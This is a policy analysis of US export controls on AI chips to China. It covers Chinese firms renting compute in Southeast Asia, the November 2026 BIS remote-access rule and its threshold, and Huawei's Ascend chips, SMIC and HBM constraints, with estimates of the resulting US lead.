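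ByteDance appears to be the largest renter. SemiAnalysis describes it as the biggest customer of Oracle, the American cloud company, and the two companies' largest joint cluster may have reached the equivalent of 250,000 B300s by the summer of 2026. According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), Chinese banks have pledged $18.9 billion towards a ByteDance loan, reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia. That is 64% of the loan, so the total is close to $30 billion.

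Outsiders can only estimate how much computing power China rents abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, gives a central figure of about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value from the range assigned to each known project and adds up the results, with an allowance for unreported projects. On this estimate, rented chips made up over a third of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents available to China. A separate ChinaTalk calculation, based on the computing power Chinese models need, gave nearly the same overall total but does not confirm the rented share.

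Other estimates vary widely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts rented compute at 23% of China's total in 2026 and expects up to 32% in 2027, according to Garcia Herrero. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100 equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. All four major American cloud providers declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese companies.

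Most counts of China's chips leave out this rented compute. Barath Harithas's count left it out, and the totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cover only chips that Chinese companies own. The compute ratios in earlier sections that are based on such counts therefore overstate the American advantage as long as Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

ChinaTalk doubts that China can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. That delay would be a serious problem for a run spread over several countries, but not for one inside a single large cluster. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly already doing such training.

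### The House bill and the May guidance

Congress tried to close the gap first. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the government control remote use of restricted chips as it controls exports. It also needed to pass the Senate, and in April ChinaTalk still described its enactment as a possibility.

In May a different problem came up with chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought for themselves. BIS had required a licence for such sales since November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations. When the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

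An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington on 29 May, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On Sunday 31 May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sellers still needed a licence. Tech Times cites a Bloomberg report that officials then argued over whether their policy had opened a loophole, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

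The guidance did little about chips already in place. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using those chips "until further notice". The guidance also did not restrict renting, so ByteDance could still lease a Blackwell from a Malaysian company, even though it could no longer claim that its Singapore subsidiary was free to buy one.

### What the November rule requires

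BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. The rule is an interim final rule, which takes effect without waiting for public comments. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

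The main provision still regulates chips, not renting. A seller needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places also count. The provision applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it also covers a data centre that changes its use after the chips arrive. For example, an operator in Johor that takes on a large Chinese tenant a year after buying its chips needs a licence for the change.

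Because operators might spread a tenant over several sites, BIS applies the threshold to the total across "linked data centres", sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Three sites that each provide 5 million TPP to Chinese customers exceed the threshold only if they are linked.

A second provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" from those countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption applies only to this provision, so Oracle could bring chips into Malaysia without a country licence but would still need a licence to serve ByteDance with them. The South Korean site iNews24, citing The Information, reported that an earlier draft also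 named Norway and South Africa.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so to one that already has all the chips it needs.

Online shops and social networks received an exemption for recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show. It covers compute used only for this purpose, and operators have to report that use. ByteDance may benefit most, since TikTok depends on recommendations. But the same chips can train a language model, so someone will have to check how they are being used.

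The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the weights of advanced models. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

### The threshold in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. A B300 has 3.54 times the TPP, so about 214 of them, or 27 servers, reach the threshold.

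| Cluster | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 |
| The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek V3 | 32 million | 2.7 |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.6 billion | 132 |
| SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 | 24 billion | About 2,000 |

A lab just under the threshold could repeat V3's training run in about five months instead of two. A run the size of V4-Pro's pretraining would take about 14 months at the same efficiency, and the model would be badly out of date by then. Under the limit, a lab could still run useful experiments and serve a modest number of users, but it could not train a frontier model at one site.

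The threshold is fixed, so fewer chips will be enough to reach it as each chip gets more powerful. If Nvidia's chips keep improving at the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, about 10 servers will reach the threshold in two years, compared with 27 today. Small data centres that rent to a few Chinese start-ups would then need licences too, unless BIS raises the threshold.

Chinese companies could try to rent many small clusters at sites with no links between them. Replacing the 1.03 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk cites would take about 1,350 such sites, but Malaysia has 117 data centres in total. A few dozen small clusters could still support a lot of research, since many experiments need only a few hundred chips each.

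### What the rule could add to the lead

If the rule removed a share s of China's compute and nothing replaced it, the lag formula from the first section gives the added lag in months:

added lag = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(c × a)

The table uses c = 4 and a = 3.

| Estimate of the rented share | Share of China's compute | Added lag if all of it goes | Added lag if half goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 23% | 1.3 months | 0.6 months |
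| ChinaTalk, low | 25% | 1.4 months | 0.6 months |
| Institute for Progress, 2027 | 32% | 1.9 months | 0.8 months |
| ChinaTalk, central | 36% | 2.2 months | 1.0 months |
| ChinaTalk, high | 50% | 3.3 months | 1.4 months |

ChinaTalk's central figures give an R of about 6.1 and a lag of 8.7 months if the United States can use the world's other 17.2 million H100 equivalents. If China lost its rented chips, R would rise to 9.6 and the lag to 10.9 months. If American customers took over those chips, the lag would grow by another 0.3 months. The rule could therefore bring the lead close to 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range, but only if it cut off nearly all the rented chips and China found no substitute.

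The leading laboratories could lose much more than the national average. Chinese companies increasingly use Chinese chips at home to answer users' requests but prefer Nvidia's for training, so rented chips probably make up a larger share of their training compute than of their total compute. A laboratory that did three-quarters of its training abroad and lost all of that capacity would fall 6.7 months further behind. Moonshot's warning that losing foreign compute would double the time between its releases suggests a loss on that scale, though the company has reason to exaggerate. DeepSeek would lose little because its chips are in China.

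None of this can be observed yet. Existing tenants can keep training until February, and a licence requirement is a ban only if BIS refuses the licences. Chinese companies will mostly have trained the models they release in early 2027 on compute they had before the rule. Any effect on the measured lag would probably appear in the second half of 2027, when it will be hard to separate from the effects of American safeguards against distillation. Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, licence approvals and cancelled leases, all of which should change sooner.

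### What sellers know about their customers

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, and a chip may pass through several companies before anyone rents it. Nvidia sells to a server maker, which sells to a data-centre operator, which may lease a building to a cloud company with customers of its own. A Chinese laboratory could also rent through a shell company in a third country, so even an honest seller can be fooled. A seller can't protect itself by refusing to look, because US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it.

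BIS therefore requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its demand for "robust due diligence". Large tenants will find it hard to hide, since few companies need 50,000 chips and their bankers and builders usually know who they are. Smaller customers of specialist AI cloud companies are harder to identify. ChinaTalk considers Chinese use of those companies the least understood part of the market, and says Washington should make cloud providers identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024.

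Access to rented chips is easier to revoke than access to smuggled ones. An operator in Johor can cut off a tenant in an afternoon, but Washington cannot recover a chip smuggled into Inner Mongolia. This is also a reason not to ban renting entirely. A Chinese company that rents under licence depends on American permission and leaves records of how much compute it uses, while one that turns to smugglers does neither. Licensing has this advantage only if somebody reads the records and Washington is willing to refuse renewals.

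### Operators, lenders and host countries

Malaysia has the most to lose. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of the country's total. A property consultant told him that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But he added that operators sometimes reserve more electricity than they expect to use, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

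Malaysia's government has so far cooperated in public. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, the trade ministry told data centres not to host or serve them, and promised that Malaysia would not become a channel for evading export controls. Malaysia has reason to be careful, because the rule provides for import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

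Lenders reacted within days. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, and 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Alibaba warned the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad.

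Cloud companies are likely to focus their objections on the threshold and the linked sites. Operators connect data centres for ordinary reasons, such as backup, and may find that small Chinese tenants in several countries add up to more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions will want to know whether BIS now thinks they broke the law.

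Local operators also have cause to complain, because an American cloud company can import chips into the five countries without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one even if it has no Chinese customers. Washington may see this as a benefit, since the rule moves capacity to companies it can supervise, but the unequal treatment gives the host countries a reason to doubt that security is the only motive.

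### Demand for Chinese chips

The rule should create customers for China's own chipmakers, as critics of export controls often argue a ban does, but those chipmakers already struggle to meet demand. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival chip from Cambricon perform 55% to 75% below an H100. At that level, replacing 1.03 million rented H100 equivalents would take between 2.3 million and 4.1 million Chinese chips. ChinaTalk counted a total of 1.25 million of Huawei's two main AI chips since early 2024.

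Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's expected production of AI compute in 2026 at under 4% of Nvidia's, so in the short run the extra demand would raise prices and lengthen queues more than it would raise output. The rule would help the American lead at first, but over several years a guaranteed market could help Chinese chipmakers pay for better designs and software, and ByteDance's engineers would have a stronger reason to make their models run on Chinese chips.

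### China's response and the Trump-Xi talks

On 17 November China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures without naming any, and a foreign ministry spokesman promised to "do what is necessary", according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China has strong means of retaliation, above all its dominance of rare earths and other critical minerals.

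*US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Donald Trump was due in China that same week and that his administration was divided over chip sales. The trip did not delay the rule, which took effect on 19 November. On 24 November Garcia Herrero still expected the rule's future to depend on talks before the US-China trade truce ends on 10 January, which suggests that Trump and Xi Jinping had not settled the matter. The truce ends five weeks before existing data centres need their licences, so Washington could still give up the rule in those talks before it cuts off any existing tenant.

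## Huawei and China's drive to make its own chips

Chinese companies that can't buy, smuggle or rent enough American chips have to use Chinese ones. A common objection to the export controls is that they therefore help Chinese chipmakers, giving them customers they could not have won from Nvidia, revenue to spend on better designs and factories, and a reason to hurry. On this view, the controls extend the US lead for now but create a stronger rival later. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that depriving China of American chips will make it better at producing its own and eventually weaken American leadership. Jensen Huang has complained that the controls forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a $50 billion market, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

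The objection is right only if the controls make Chinese chip output grow faster than it otherwise would, and the extra Chinese chips eventually outweigh the foreign chips that the controls keep out. A rise in Huawei's sales alone does not prove this.

### Who sells AI chips in China

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and its market share fell to 34%. The figures come from the research firm IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000, which gave it 28% of the market. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips and Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, so Huawei's increase was about half the size of Nvidia's decline.

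ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) described Huawei in June as having overtaken Nvidia in China, and Huawei's Eric Xu made the same claim in the autumn, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's count for the first half of the year does not support this, though Huawei may have passed Nvidia since.

Market share in units is also a poor measure of computing power. 凤凰网 noted that IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted. Huawei supplied over three times as much total processing performance (TPP) as Nvidia if those chips were all H20s, but about half as much if they were all H200s.

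Huawei is getting the revenue predicted in the objection. It expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in ai chip revenue this year*.

### Ascend chips compared with Nvidia's

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor and different memory.

| Chip | TPP compared with an H100 | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
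|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 100% | 80 | 3.4 |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | About 80% | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR (2026) | About 50% | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | About 50% | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 354% | 288 | 8.0 |

Nvidia's B300 has about seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, which is consistent with the gain of about sevenfold in four years that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured.

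The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can write its answers, so Huawei is more competitive at running models for users than at training them.

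Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and has about 20% more TPP than Nvidia's standard rack of 72 B300s, but the customer has to house and power more than five times as many chips. Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips in its next system, but that network cannot carry traffic from all of them at full speed. Its performance will depend on software that assigns work so that chips exchanging a lot of data are close together.

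Software is another weakness. The best AI laboratories have used Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, for years, finding faults and getting them fixed. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, less than its specifications suggest. Chinese laboratories could improve CANN as American ones improved CUDA, and the controls give them a reason to try. This is probably the most plausible way for the controls to spur Chinese progress, because it needs engineers' time but no restricted machines.

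### Repeated exposures at SMIC

SMIC makes Huawei's newer processors without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which it has never been able to buy. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. SMIC's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres.

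When the lines of a layer are too close together for one DUV exposure, SMIC splits the pattern across several masks. It prints and etches the first set of lines, then prints the next set in the gaps, and so on. This technique, called multi-patterning, can produce a 7-nanometre-class chip and perhaps a 5-nanometre one.

A layer that needs four exposures occupies the machine about four times as long as a layer that needs one. Each extra exposure can also ruin a chip, for example by landing a few nanometres out of place. If each one ruins 1% of the chips, 40 extra exposures leave 67% of them working, and if each ruins 2%, they leave 45%. TrendForce (2025) relayed an assessment that multi-patterning would make it hard for Huawei's chips to match American ones on cost.

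Large chips lose the most to defects. If defects fall evenly over a wafer, the share of chips without any is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor of which 70% work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work.

Manufacturing defects help to explain why the Ascend 950 has less computing power than its predecessor, the 910C. The 910C joins two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 joins two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones, so Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer by making the smaller dies. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whose better factories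 could make large dies economically.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. An Ascend processor made by SMIC takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished package, compared with three at TSMC for a similar process, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware.

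Wafer supply may not be limiting Huawei's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, and that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. Huawei competes for those wafers with designers of phone processors and with Cambricon, which hopes to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Huawei is also building its own factories.

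### The shortage of memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need, is harder to get. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate production, and since the controls of December 2024 they have needed licences to sell most HBM to China.

Huawei relied on stockpiled foreign components in 2025. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million dies made at TSMC. Chinese companies had also bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output shows how much the company still depends on foreign memory.

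| Chip | Output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 16% of these 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Half have no HBM, which is why Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for reading users' prompts, which needs a lot of computing power but less bandwidth. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from jumps in two distributors' revenue.

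SemiAnalysis expects ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading memory maker, to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT's products are about two generations behind. According to AI Frontiers, CXMT has faced somewhat weaker restrictions than SMIC, but it cannot buy EUV machines either. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make that year.

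### The attempt to build an EUV machine

A Chinese EUV machine would remove the main restriction on SMIC. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former engineers from the Dutch manufacturer ASML, had completed a prototype early that year. It filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

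Even then, China would need years to get from a prototype to a factory. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines reached the market in 2019. China should be quicker, since it knows the method works and employs people who have done it before, but it still has to find or build the mirrors, light sources and thousands of other parts. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines to make a difference before 2030.

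Huawei also plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it hopes to pack transistors as densely as a 1.4-nanometre process would. It is starting with phone processors, which are small and run cool. The first Ascend chip with stacked logic should arrive in 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to stack much denser circuits.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

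Huawei has shown that its chips can train a large model. In May 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They averaged 30% of their peak speed, close to what DeepSeek got from its H800s when training V3. iFlytek says it trained its reasoning model Spark X1 on Chinese hardware, and Z.ai said the same of GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026. None of these three models was the best Chinese model in general ability.

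The strongest laboratories have had more trouble training models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a planned model, R2, on Ascends but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. DeepSeek said it trained V4 on Ascends, but the technical evidence points to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In July 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that domestic chips held more than half of the Chinese market, while Nvidia still dominated the most demanding work. So far, Chinese chips have helped laboratories mostly by taking over other jobs, such as serving users, which frees Nvidia chips for training.

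### McGuire's estimate of the two companies' output

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), answered the objection in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. He multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the chips' TPP, taking performance from the companies' published roadmaps and quantities from public estimates. Because Huawei's output was so uncertain, he used a median case and an aggressive case with twice as many chips.

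| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case Huawei's share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027, even though the number of chips it makes rises from about 9% of Nvidia's to 20%. The share falls because the average Nvidia chip improves several times over in those two years, while SMIC's process keeps Huawei's average chip from improving at all. McGuire concludes that the controls are working and that fear of Huawei is no reason to relax them.

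His median case was too low. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, as in his aggressive case, and would make 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch still reached nearly the same conclusion as he did. It estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6% under the assumptions most favourable to Huawei. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a figure of less than 1%, but it counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all Huawei's American competitors.

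These shares imply a long US lead if China had only the chips it makes itself. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so all Chinese chipmakers together would produce the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in 2026. Nvidia makes 21 times as much. At the growth rates in the first section (compute up fourfold a year, algorithms threefold), that ratio gives a lag of 14.7 months, within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24. Subtracting Nvidia's sales to other countries would lower the ratio, while adding Google's and Amazon's own chips would raise it. McGuire estimates that Google's 2025 chips had about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's.

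### Subsidies from before the controls

China was funding its chip industry long before the US controls of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and the following year its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for self-sufficiency. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* puts state funding for the industry at over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, argues from this history that the controls did not start the drive for self-sufficiency, and that they make it harder by withholding lithography machines, HBM and design software.

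That answers only part of the objection. The state could fund chip factories before 2022, but until the controls changed the options available to Alibaba and ByteDance, it could not easily persuade them to use worse chips with worse software instead of Nvidia's. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that American restrictions appear to have increased Chinese substitution. They also describe how Huawei, after losing access to parts of Google's Android, built up its own operating system, which other companies now use.

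Huawei has had a reason to hurry since 2019, when the first Trump administration cut it off from American technology. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* calls the Chinese response a whole-of-nation effort that matters more than smuggling. Some of that effort would exist without the controls, but nobody has measured how much.

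### Why a few per cent could still be enough

Even if Huawei's output is only a small share of Nvidia's, it might be enough to equip one leading laboratory. Unemployment Labs estimated that DeepSeek needed at most 2,500 Blackwells for V4-Pro. Together, those chips have less than 1% of the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's 2026 output. If Huawei's software were good enough, China could train many models of that size without American chips.

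The largest AI data centres are becoming too big for Huawei's chips to match, though. In December 2025 McGuire put the largest at the equivalent of 275,000 H200s. Huawei's chips for 2026 come to about 490,000 H100 equivalents, excluding the 950PR, which is poorly suited to training. That would have been more than enough to match the largest site of a year ago, but it is only a third of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

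McGuire's argument is weaker where it relies on roadmaps. Huawei knows American officials read its announcements, so it could have reason to hide progress as well as exaggerate it. McGuire took the weaker Ascend 950 as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling, while Epoch AI attributes it to a sensible decision to use smaller dies. Nvidia's plans can slip too, and the large systems planned around its Rubin Ultra chip have reportedly been delayed to 2028.

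Quantities are even less certain, with estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranging from the 200,000 chips that the US government expected to SemiAnalysis's 805,000. Some figures also count dies rather than chips, and each 910C chip needs two dies. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a target of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, including existing stock. If today's estimates were too low by a factor of four, roughly the gap between the two 2025 estimates, Huawei would have 15% of Nvidia's output. A China that relied on its own chips would then lag the US by 6.7 months less than today's estimates imply.

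Huawei's output could also jump once a bottleneck is removed. If SMIC has spare capacity and memory is what limits Huawei, each new HBM line at CXMT would let Huawei use more of that capacity to produce finished chips. McGuire himself accepts, in the CFR interview *Are We Ready*, that Chinese companies have caught up in technologies where people thought they couldn't.

Epoch AI modeled an optimistic scenario in which China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030. Memory production would roughly double each year in this scenario, while the total computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Even if Nvidia stopped growing in 2028, it would still make about seven times as much computing power as Huawei in 2030. As memory becomes easier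 to get, SMIC's old process becomes the tighter limit, so more memory would help China less than it seems to unless it also gets extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

### Controls on chips and controls on machines

The argument that export controls spur China to make its own chips is much stronger against a ban on selling chips than against a ban on selling the machines that make them, because a chip ban creates demand for Chinese chips. A machine ban limits the number and quality of chips that Chinese factories can make. With both in force, Chinese customers compete for a small number of chips, so prices rise more than output.

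The worst combination for the United States would be a chip ban without controls on chipmaking machines, because Huawei would then have a guaranteed market and could buy the best tools to serve it. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supports the allied restrictions on chipmaking machines but says broad chip bans speed up China's rise. With machine controls and no broad chip ban, China would have fewer chips of its own in the long run but many more American ones immediately.

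The two sides in the dispute often have different controls in mind, so both can be right. In Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, Nvidia says that the controls "only fueled America's foreign competitors", referring to the demand created by a chip ban. In the same article, the policy analyst Gregory Allen says Huawei's chips are "lousy" because of the controls, referring to the decision to stop TSMC from making them, which limited supply.

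Export controls on chipmaking machines also encourage Chinese toolmaking, because they give SMIC and CXMT a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers they once ignored. Huawei has set up a toolmaking company, SiCarrier. But copying a lithography machine is harder than designing a chip, and revenue from Huawei's Ascend chips does little to help until a replacement for the foreign machines works.

The controls on machines also have gaps in areas where China is making progress. Much of the equipment for bonding one chip to another, which LogicFolding requires, is not export-controlled. Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Epoch AI points out that Huawei will need restricted tools to stack three or more layers, so the gap probably helps it most in the next few years.

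### The Cold War record

The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through a committee called CoCom. Historians have studied several cases in which the Soviet Union tried to replace what it could not buy.

The closest parallel is Soviet-bloc computing. Davis and Goodman, in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978), describe how the bloc set out to duplicate IBM's System/360. IBM announced the System/360 in 1964, and the first copies appeared in 1972, by which time IBM had introduced its successor. In *Chip War*, Chris Miller cites a 1985 CIA study which found that the Soviets regularly produced copies of American microprocessors, about five years late. The bloc kept copying without closing the gap, and supporters of the present controls hope for the same outcome with China.

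An embargo on steel pipe shows more clearly how export controls can push a country to expand its own production. In 1962 the NATO countries agreed to stop selling the Soviet Union wide pipe, which it needed for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. Bruce Jentleson's *Pipeline Politics* (1986) found that the embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year, while the Soviet Union expanded its own production of wide pipe. That production did not fully replace imports, and by 1970 the Soviet Union was again buying large quantities of West German pipe.

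Delaying a rival is worth more when the technology improves quickly, which makes Soviet pipe a poor guide to AI chips. Pipe technology hardly changed, so once Soviet mills could roll wide pipe, they had caught up for good. If the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured continues, a chipmaker that reaches Nvidia's present level four years from now will still be behind Nvidia by a factor of about seven.

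The comparison with the Soviet computer industry also makes export controls look too effective. Goodman and other specialists blamed much of the industry's backwardness on central planning, which gave factories little reason to satisfy users, so the embargo was not the only cause of the five-year gap. China has competing private companies, skilled engineers, a huge electronics industry and far more trade with the West than the Soviet Union ever had, so it should be better at replacing restricted imports. However, EUV machines depend on a few suppliers in allied countries, which gives the allies a narrower chokepoint than CoCom usually had. Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, *Economic Containment* (1992), found that the allies cooperated best when the restrictions had a clear military purpose and worst when Washington wanted to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole.

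### Near and distant dates

If the controls buy a lead now at the cost of a stronger rival later, their value depends on when AI becomes powerful enough for a lead to be decisive. Suppose a chip control doubles the compute ratio at the end of 2026, which adds 3.3 months to the lead, but also makes China's compute grow faster each year by a fraction g. The gain disappears after

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years

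and from then on the control makes the lead shorter than it would have been. The last column of the table assumes that machine controls hold back the extra growth until 2030.

| Extra growth in China's compute each year | Time until the gain is gone | Date, if the extra growth starts at once | Date, if it starts in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.2 years | 2041 | 2044 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2034 | 2037 |
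| 20% | 3.8 years | 2030 | 2033 |
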